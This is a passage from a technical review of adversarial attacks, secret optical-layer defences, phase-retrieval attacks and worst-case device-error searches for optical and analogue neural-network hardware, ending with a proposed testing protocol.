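Jiao, Song and Xiang (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network*, attacked a linear classifier with 784 input pixels and ten classes. The classifier would run on a mesh of 16 interferometers that multiplies by a 4 by 4 matrix. A program splits each class's 784 weights into 49 blocks of 16 and resets the mesh for each block, 490 times per image. The classifier scored 91.3% on handwritten digits and 83.5% on clothing.

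The attack lowers the score of the correct class k, raises the score of the runner-up l, and penalises changes to the image with a strength γ. (The printed formula has the two classes the wrong way round, but the description makes the aim clear.) Jiao and colleagues find the altered image in 300 small steps. For a linear classifier, these steps lead to

x′ = x − (w_k − w_l)/(2γ)

where w_k and w_l are the weights of the two classes. In the small example from the first section, the weights are (3, 1) and (−1, 4), the inputs are (2, 1) and A leads by 5. With their γ of 2, the attack subtracts (4, −3)/4 and gives the inputs (1, 1.75), so B now leads by 1.25. The formula adds the same pattern to every image that has the same top two classes.

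Jiao and colleagues tried the attack on 200 correctly classified images from each dataset and fooled the classifier on 84% of the digits and 88% of the clothes. With so few images, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. When the attacker had to make the classifier choose a specific wrong class, which is harder, the attack succeeded on 61.87% of the digits and 50% of the clothes, even though γ was set to 1, which allowed changes twice as large.

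The study included no device errors and no experiments on a chip. Its calculations multiply by the exact trained matrix, so a digital computer with the same weights would give the same answers and attack success rates. The study shows that an error-free mesh is as vulnerable as the matrix it computes, but it can't show whether the errors of a real mesh would make it more or less vulnerable.

The formulas given earlier suggest that hardware errors would do little to weaken an attack built from the weight file. With 2% splitter errors, a 4 by 4 mesh has a matrix error of about 5%, and the pair of meshes that a general matrix needs has an error of about 7%. The attack depends on the difference between two rows of weights. If this difference is a fifth as large as the weights, the errors are 35% of its size, and the attack would still keep about 94% of its effect.

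Other security research on photonic chips concerns attacks on the hardware rather than the inputs. *The Unlikely Hero* (2024) studies attackers who flip bits in the stored weights, and *PrometheusFree* (2024) covers lasers aimed at the chip to cause faults. *Inverse-designed nanophotonic neural network accelerators for ultra-compact optical computing* (2025) reports a real chip that tolerated errors in the phase of its inputs, but those errors were not chosen to mislead it.

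### A hidden layer of scattered light

The defence by Cappelli and colleagues, described earlier, hides one layer of a digital network inside an optical processor from the French company LightOn. For a binary input x, the processor's camera records the brightness

y = |Ux|²

where U is the unknown matrix of the scattering material, with complex numbers as entries. People call the matrix random, but *Random Projections through multiple optical scattering* (2015) stresses that scattering is linear, deterministic and reproducible. Apart from camera noise, the same input gives the same output every time, so the defence relies on a secret, not on randomness.

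Backpropagation can't pass through a layer with unknown weights, because it multiplies the correction signal by the transpose of those weights. For the layer below the processor, Cappelli and colleagues therefore use direct feedback alignment, which multiplies the network's final error by a fixed random matrix B. The layer's weights gradually adjust until these corrections point in a useful direction. Ordinary backpropagation then carries these corrections to the layers further down.

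The researchers placed the processor in VGG-16, an image classifier, and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD on the real optics. The attacker used either the made-up corrections or a smooth approximation of the layer with another random matrix in place of U. Accuracy under attack was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than for an undefended network. This was a weak test of whether U stays secret, because the attacker never tried to measure it.

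In the other tests, the optics contributed less to robustness. Against a query attack that searches through blocks of pixels, a simulated processor lowered the success rate from 100% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and to 76% on CIFAR-100. The attack still fooled the classifier on most images within 15,000 queries, and much of the improvement came from rounding the signals to binary values. Against transferred attacks, the whole benefit came from the unusual training, since a network with this training and no optical layer resisted them better than one with both.

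Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021), in *ROPUST*, then combined the hidden layer with adversarial training. They took nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and froze each network's image-processing layers. They replaced the final classifier with a small digital layer, the optical processor (512 inputs and 8,000 outputs) and another digital layer. Training the new parts on ordinary images took about ten minutes.

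Each network was tested with AutoAttack, which here combined two versions of PGD, the Square attack and an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. The new classifier raised accuracy under attack for all nine networks and lowered ordinary accuracy in only one. In simulations of one network, removing either the secrecy of the matrix or the unusual training caused a large drop in accuracy under PGD.

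Retraining an ordinary digital classifier on unaltered images gave the same gain against the Square attack, so the gain did not come from the optics. The researchers could not explain why retraining had this effect.

### Recovering the matrix

An attacker with physical access to the processor can display chosen inputs and record the outputs. The camera measures only brightness, so the attacker must infer the phases, a problem called phase retrieval. Suppose one camera pixel has the hidden entries 1 and i. The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give brightnesses of 1, 1 and 2. The entries 1 and −i would give the same brightnesses as 1 and i for every real input.

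Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Optical System Identification by Numerical Interferometry*, solved the problem on a real LightOn processor. They displayed each test pattern again with a known reference pattern subtracted. If the light fields of the two patterns are drawn as points in a plane, the new brightness is the squared distance between them. Distances to three reference points that don't lie on one line fix a point's position, which gives its phase. They used 15 to 20 references to reduce the effect of noise. Once the phases are known, the entries of U follow from linear equations.

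The method took about a minute to recover a matrix of 32,768 by 1,024 entries, eight times as many as the matrix in *ROPUST* has. The LightOn team's more reassuring estimate of 72 minutes for a 32% error applies to a much larger matrix. It also appears to come from the last row of Gupta and colleagues' results, where 32% is the error of a picture reconstructed with the matrix, not of the matrix itself. The earlier estimate that an attacker with a 32% matrix error keeps 95% of the effect is therefore of little use for judging this processor.

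In *ROPUST*, the LightOn team built two phase-retrieval attacks against their own defence. In an idealised version, the attacker knows some columns of the matrix, each with limited accuracy:

U′ = αU + (1 − α)R

Here R is an unrelated random matrix and α measures the attacker's knowledge. The attacker guesses the remaining columns. Accuracy under attack fell sharply once α and the share of known columns passed a threshold, so even rough knowledge could be enough for an effective attack. Numerical experiments to find where Gupta and colleagues' method falls on this scale showed that it reduced the robustness only partly, and that the defended network still did better than the original one.

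*ROPUST* gives the explanation that phase retrieval finds a matrix with the right outputs but not the right entries. This argument is weak. If two matrices give the same brightness for every binary input, their rows can differ only in ways that the camera can't register, such as the swap of i and −i above. Those differences don't change the slopes that an attacker needs either. Comparing entries would count them as errors and understate what the attacker knows. A retrieved matrix could still fail because its outputs are only roughly right, but *ROPUST* doesn't separate this cause from wrong entries.

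Measuring scattering matrices has also become routine in optics. *Largest eigenvalue statistics of wavefront shaping in complex scattering media* (2025) describes a measured matrix of 4,096 by 1,024 entries, about the same number as in the defence. *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* (2026) reports measuring an optical fibre with about 7,500 input patterns and 173,000 camera positions, and calculating the patterns that focus light through it, within several minutes. Both measurements used a second beam as a reference, which an attacker would have to build into the device. *High-fidelity near-diffraction-limited projection through scattering with reference-less transmission matrix* (2024) recovers the matrix from brightness alone, without the extra beam, and uses it to predict new outputs.

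### What a secret matrix protects

If the owner keeps the scattering material's matrix secret, an attacker who steals every file still lacks one layer of the classifier. The attacker can't calculate that layer either. *Broadband Control of Light through Complex Media* (2026) explains that nobody knows the microscopic structure of such a material accurately enough to predict its matrix. The owner can also replace the matrix, for example by changing the wavelength of the laser.

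Keeping the matrix secret protects much less against an attacker who can send inputs directly to the processor and read its raw outputs, because they can use this access to measure the matrix. Changing the matrix every hour doesn't help if measuring it takes a minute.

Some attacks, such as query attacks, don't require knowledge of the hidden matrix. An attacker could also target the digital layers in front of the processor, changing an image until the signals entering the optics resemble those of another class. The matrix would then process those signals as usual. Neither LightOn study reports this attack.

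### A deepfake detector from 2026

*Scalable, Energy-Efficient Optical-Neural Architecture for Multiplexed Deepfake Video Detection* (Kashani, Chen and Ozcan, 2026) is the most recent optical study with adversarial inputs. A digital network turns the frames of 15 videos into one phase pattern on a spatial light modulator. The light then travels to pairs of detectors, one pair per video, and the system classifies each video as real or fake according to which detector in its pair receives more light. It classified 97.79% of videos correctly on optical hardware and 98.12% in simulation.

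Kashani and colleagues simulated ten attackers who knew nothing about the detector. Each used PGD on a separate digital network to find a single pattern to add to every frame of any video, with ε between 1/255 and 8/255. They applied the patterns to a fully digital detector and to optical versions with zero, one or two diffractive layers between the SLM and the detectors. The version with two layers had a 5 to 12% lower attack success rate than the digital one, and correctly recognised 10 to 25% more of the real videos.

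Only the version without diffractive layers existed as hardware, so the best result comes from simulation, which can overstate the performance of such systems. *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics* (2026) compares simulated and measured results for a different device, which generates images with one diffractive layer. Its simulated images scored 92.9 and its measured images scored 131.08, where lower is better. Part of that gap may come from sample size, since the measured score used 1,000 images and the simulated score used 5,000.

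The gain also seems to come from recognising real videos, which matters less than catching fakes, because someone who spreads a deepfake wants the detector to call it real. If the attack test used equal numbers of real and fake videos, as the main test did, then recognising 10 to 25 percentage points more of the real ones raises overall accuracy by 5 to 12.5 points. That is the whole reported advantage, so the optical version was probably no better at catching attacked fakes.

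Kashani and colleagues credit the robustness to the physical concealment of the diffractive layers, but concealment can't explain this result, because the simulated attackers didn't use either detector's parameters. Kashani and colleagues also argue that a white-box attacker would have to map each layer's surface at the finest scale that light can resolve. But an attacker who has the device could instead display known patterns, record the detector readings and fit a model to them, much as phase retrieval does for a scattering layer.

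## Typical devices, bad devices and how to test for them

Two copies of a physical classifier with the same weight file are slightly different networks, so measurements on one chip or optical bench may not hold for another. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) point out in *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* that developers can't know a network's exact accuracy until they load it onto a particular copy. Anyone who sells or relies on such devices needs to know how many copies fall short of a requirement, and by how much.

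### What a random sample can tell

Engineers usually simulate the whole population of devices. They first measure how far real devices deviate from their targets. They then use those measurements to draw a random error for every weight, run the test images, and repeat with new errors. Each set of errors represents one copy of the chip.

Yan, Juan and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators*, drew 10,000 sets of weight errors for a small digit classifier and recorded how the ten class scores for one image changed. The changes in each score closely followed a normal distribution, as they did in networks of up to 110 layers. The flip formula from the section on random noise therefore also gives the share of copies that get an image wrong, with σ as the standard deviation of the lead across copies. However, 10,000 draws rarely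 go beyond four standard deviations, so they can't confirm that the normal curve holds further out.

A random sample also gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a device fails if its accuracy is below 85%, and a share p of all devices fail. The chance that 1,000 random devices include no failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 2.5% for p = 0.37%. If 1,000 devices are tested and none fail, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval for p is therefore 0.37%.

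| Devices tested without a failure | Upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 59 | 6.1% |
| 300 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 100,000 | 0.0037% |

The calculation does not show how bad the failures are. If 1,000 copies all score between 88% and 90%, a few copies in every thousand could still fail, and their accuracy could be 84% or 10%.

### Searching for the worst device

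An ordinary adversarial attack keeps the weights fixed and looks for the most harmful change to the input. A worst-device search keeps the images fixed and looks for the most harmful hardware errors within the manufacturer's limits. In a crossbar the limit comes from write-verify, a procedure that programs a memory device, reads it back and applies correcting pulses until its conductance is close enough to the target. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, write the problem as

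minimise over ΔW: the number of test images x for which f(W + ΔW, x) = t
subject to: |ΔWᵢ| ≤ 0.03 for every weight i

where f is the network, W the intended weights, ΔW the errors and t the correct class of x.

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of correct answers, because a tiny change in a weight usually changes no answers. The search therefore minimises the total lead of the correct classes, counting the lead as zero once an image is misclassified. The printed formula has the sign reversed. A penalty holds down the largest weight error, and a constant c sets the balance between the penalty and the total lead. The search is tuned to find the largest c that keeps every error within 0.03. The table gives simulated accuracy.

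| Network and images | No errors | Worst of 100,000 random devices | Searched device |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

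Random testing gave some warning for the networks that lost 25 points or more, but almost none for LeNet. It was also slower. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, testing 100,000 random devices took 160 days, while the search took two.

The worst LeNet device labelled most digits as 1 and more than half of the 1s as 2 or 3. Its average confidence was 0.90 when it was wrong and 0.47 when it was right, so an owner couldn't identify such a chip by looking for low confidence. Most of its weights had either no error or almost the maximum of 0.03.

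A rough formula from Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, explains why random devices came nowhere near the searched one. Suppose that each of D independent errors can raise the network's loss by up to a, and that the effects add up. The worst device then raises the loss by D·a. On a random device most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is a√(D/3). The largest change among N random devices is about √(2 ln N) times as big as that, so the worst device exceeds it by a factor of

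√(3D/(2 ln N))

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which gives a factor of about 1,200 for 100,000 random devices. This number is only a guide, because the effects in a real network don't simply add up. Drawing more devices hardly helps, since the factor depends on N only through the square root of its logarithm.

### An optical processor with 32 tolerances

An optical system can have far fewer independent errors, because one misplaced part affects thousands of weights at once. With 32 errors and 200 random devices, the formula gives a factor of only 3. Roy, Yoo and colleagues measured the gap in a simulation released in October 2026.

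The simulated network does regression, not classification. It predicts physical quantities such as the pressure at each point in a fluid, and its error is the relative difference from the true values. Nobody has built the device, and the tolerances are plausible values, not measurements. Each of the four optical layers filters its input with two lenses and a mask, and has eight properties that can vary: the sideways position of the mask in two directions, the focus, the tilt in two directions, the crosstalk between pixels, the contrast between bright and dark pixels, and the phase of a reference beam.

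The study covers 120 trained networks, from four tasks, six training methods and five random starting points. For each network, it used several search methods to look for the worst combination of the 32 properties within their tolerances. The searches chose a device using 64 inputs, and its error was measured on different inputs so that the result wouldn't be specific to those 64. In all 120 cases, this device had a higher error than any of 1,000 random devices. Its error was 1.06 to 2.71 times that of the worst of those 1,000, and 1.08 to 3.10 times that of the worst of 200.

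Part of the gap could come from the search's larger budget of 16,256 simulated devices per network. Roy, Yoo and colleagues therefore gave random testing the same budget on 24 networks, and the search still found errors 1.21 to 2.26 times as high. For four networks they tried 100,000 random devices, and none was as bad as the one the search found. Even worse devices may exist. A method that guarantees an upper limit on the error worked only for very small tolerances, and at the full tolerances its limit was at least 600 million times the highest error found.

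Many of the bad devices were unusually good in some respects. For networks trained on random devices, the search often found a device with the least crosstalk the tolerances allowed, almost perfect alignment and the lowest contrast. The networks had probably adapted to a typical amount of blur, and a sharper device was unlike most of those used in training. A test that includes only blurred and misaligned devices would miss these cases.

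The average error is also a poor guide to how tight the tolerances need to be. Widening all tolerances eightfold in the simulation raised the average error of random devices by at most 75%, but raised the searched error by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1.

Engineers in other fields already use random testing for safety decisions. In nuclear safety analysis, a common method is to run a simulation 59 times with random inputs and take the largest result as a limit. With 95% confidence, this limit lies above 95% of all possible results, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 5%. In one of the four tasks, predicting flow in a heat exchanger, there were 11 networks for which all 1,000 random devices got the average pressure right to within 1%, but the device found by search did not.

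### How likely a very bad device is

Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, estimate that the worst case in a crossbar has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and conclude that it is too unlikely to be a practical test of a chip. They propose using the k-th percentile performance instead, which is the accuracy that all but k% of devices exceed. To estimate it for k = 1, they simulate 10,000 devices, sort them by accuracy and take the 100th from the bottom.

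The 1st percentile is much harder to measure on real chips than in simulation. To be 95% sure that a sample includes a chip from the worst 1%, engineers would have to test 299 chips, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 5%. For the worst 5%, 59 chips are enough. Most figures for the 1st percentile will therefore come from simulation, and their accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated errors are.

The percentile also ignores how badly the devices below it perform. A company that sells a million chips would ship about 10,000 that score below the 1st percentile. For uses where a failure could kill someone, Yan, Hu and Shi recommend testing every chip after programming instead of a random sample. This removes the need to estimate from a sample, but each result is valid only until the chip drifts.

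The estimate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ also assumes that errors are independent, but in practice many share a cause. A factory may etch a whole wafer too deeply, or four screens may come from the same faulty batch. Roy, Yoo and colleagues also simulated devices in which each property had the same error in all four layers, which left eight independent errors instead of 32. On two of the three tasks they tested, the worst device found by search was as bad as with 32. The chance that every error falls in the most harmful tenth of its range is 10⁻³² with 32 independent errors and 10⁻⁸ with eight, so shared causes make bad devices far more likely, though still very rare.

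A saboteur who can reprogram a chip could also deliberately introduce the errors found by search, even if they are unlikely to arise by chance. These errors all lie within the write-verify limit, so checking each conductance against its target would find nothing wrong. Running test images would reveal the damage at once.

### Making bad devices rarer or less harmful

A tighter write-verify limit reduces the harm that errors can do. To keep the device found by their search within 5 points of error-free accuracy, Yan, Hu and Shi had to reduce the limit from 0.03 to 0.009 for LeNet, 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for ConvNet. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy stayed below 20% even with a limit of 0.001. Programming to such limits would take an extremely long time, because each device needs many more rounds of pulses.

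Selective write-verify saves time by checking only the weights that matter most. Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, a summary of the same group's work from March 2026, describe how it works:

1. Estimate how much an error in each weight would raise the network's loss.
2. Rank the weights by this estimate. Size is a poor guide, because large weights aren't always the sensitive ones.
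3. Program all the devices, then verify them group by group, starting with the most sensitive.
4. Stop when the accuracy reaches the target.

According to slides on the website of ASP-DAC, a chip-design conference, verifying 10% of the devices was enough and made programming ten times faster. But the method was designed to preserve average accuracy. It enforces no limit on the errors of the other 90%, so a search over those devices could try larger errors and find an even worse chip.

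Training can also help. Training on searched errors works like adversarial training, but it looks for the worst weight errors at each step instead of the worst input changes. The table gives simulated accuracy from Yan, Hu and Shi for the searched device with a limit of 0.03.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | Noise injection | Training on searched errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 7.35% | 18.58% | 98.26% |
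| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.27% | 63.71% | 67.09% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.00% | 32.84% | 34.84% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.00% | 3.57% | 7.41% |

Training on errors found by search almost solved the problem for LeNet, the simplest network. For the other networks, it beat noise injection by less than the variation between training runs. The same search produced both the training errors and the test errors, so a different search might find worse devices.

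In the optical simulation, Roy, Yoo and colleagues fine-tuned networks on a mixture of random devices and devices found by a two-step search. Error on the device found by the search was 13 to 44% lower, depending on the task, than after the same fine-tuning on random devices alone. The mixture also gave the lowest average error on an ideal device among the methods that trained on varying devices, but it needed about twice as much computation per training step. Networks trained only on small pixel errors, with all 32 device properties at their ideal values, did far worse, and their error on the device found by the search was 3.7 to 39.9 times their error on an ideal one.

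Yan, Qin and colleagues aim to improve 1st-percentile accuracy instead of worst-case accuracy. They inject normally distributed noise during training but replace every value above a threshold with the threshold itself. With a threshold of 1, draws of −1.5, 0.4 and 1.8 become −1.5, 0.4 and 1. In simulations, this right-censored noise raised the 1st-percentile accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers by up to 26% compared with ordinary noise injection.

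The theory behind the method is doubtful. Yan, Qin and colleagues argue that censored noise leaves the loss with a steeper slope in each weight, and that a steeper slope improves the worst percentiles. Their derivation replaces the curve of the normal distribution function with a straight line, which is inaccurate far from the centre. With the exact curve, a steeper slope makes the worst percentiles worse. For example, if a weight error δ with a standard deviation of 1 raises the loss by δ² + aδ, where a is the slope at δ = 0, the loss on the worst 1% of devices rises by at least 6.6 when a = 0 and by at least 7.8 when a = 1. The gain may come partly from tuning, because the method searches for the best noise strength, while ordinary noise injection used the strength expected on the device. The 2026 summary gives another explanation, that rare large draws dominate the training if the noise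 is not censored.

*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a trained network permanently into a material such as structured glass. The network itself couldn't be reprogrammed, so engineers would have to find harmful errors in simulation before production. The paper suggests that programmable electronics around the fixed part could make up for differences between the trained network and the manufactured one.

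### Digital chips at low voltage

At normal voltage, all copies of a digital chip that pass the factory's tests compute the same function. Some engineers give up this advantage by lowering the voltage to save energy. The energy of switching a transistor falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so the graphics processor that Omidi and colleagues ran at reduced voltage needed at least a third less energy per switch. But at low voltage, some memory cells return the wrong bit. Small differences between transistors determine which cells fail, so each chip has its own pattern of errors.

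Bit errors are rare but can be large, whereas analogue errors are mostly small and affect nearly every weight. Suppose that a weight is stored as an 8-bit number between −128 and 127, and that each bit flips with probability p. A flip changes the weight by 128 if it hits the leading bit and by 1 if it hits the last one. The mean squared error is

p·(128² + 64² + … + 1²) = 21,845p

If each bit of an 8-bit weight flips with probability p = 0.1%, the root-mean-square error is 4.7, or 3.7% of the largest weight. This is almost the same as the 3.8% programming error of the phase-change memory chip that Joshi and colleagues used. But only 0.8% of the digital weights contain an error, and the leading bit accounts for three quarters of the squared error. Engineers can remove most of this error by storing the leading bits at a higher voltage or adding check bits to them, but they can't do this for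 an analogue weight stored as a single conductance, because it has no leading bit.

Random sampling and worst-device search also work for bits that flip when digital hardware runs at reduced voltage. Unlike analogue errors, these disappear when the designer raises the voltage again.

### A test protocol

A fair test of a physical classifier's noise tolerance and adversarial robustness could follow these steps:

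1. **Test several devices.** Choose copies from different wafers or batches, because neighbouring chips share errors. Report the accuracy of each copy, including the worst. Ten copies without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 31%, so a small sample needs a worst-device search in simulation beside it.
2. **Repeat each run.** The variation between runs on one copy measures its random noise, and the variation between the averages of different copies measures their fixed errors. Ten runs on one chip, as in the experiment by Lammie and colleagues, give no information about other chips.
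3. **Test over time.** Measure accuracy just after programming, an hour later, a day later and a week later, at more than one temperature, and state when the device was recalibrated.
4. **Put simulated and measured results side by side.** Use the same images, the same number of them and the same measure of accuracy.
5. **Compare with a digital network of equal accuracy on ordinary images.** Give it the same hardware-aware training, since retraining alone made the digital network of Lammie and colleagues harder to fool.
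6. **Attack the device itself.** Try transferred attacks, attacks built from measurements of the device, and query attacks that need no gradients. Count an image as fooled if any of them succeeds.

Steps 1 to 3 are quick on a fast device. Ten copies, ten runs and four points in time make 400 passes through the test set, or four million classifications for a set of 10,000 images. The attacks take much longer, and Lammie and colleagues limited theirs to 1,000 images. At that sample size, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the test can't detect small differences in robustness.

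Comparison with a digital network is rare in optical research. *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics* (November 2026) examined 16 recent papers on optical computing systems and found none that replaced only the optical part with a standard digital module and left the rest unchanged. It proposes making this replacement routine, finding the digital module that performs equally well, and comparing the optical part's speed and energy use with that module's.

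Its own example shows why simulated and measured results should be reported together. In simulation, the optical part of the image generator from the last section was about as good as a digital network with two layers and 256 hidden units. The real device did worse than every digital replacement tested, including one with only 64 hidden units, though its score came from fewer images. The choice of an equivalent digital network therefore depends on whether the simulated or the measured optical score is used.

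In the attacks of step 6, the attacker should average repeated readings and keep increasing their number until the success rate stops rising. Testers should then run each altered image many times on the device and report both the share of runs that give a wrong answer and the share of images that fool the device at least once. The gap between these figures matters if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. Testers should also try the altered images on the other copies of the device. If images built on one copy also fool the rest, an attacker needs to measure only that copy, and the differences between copies give no protection.
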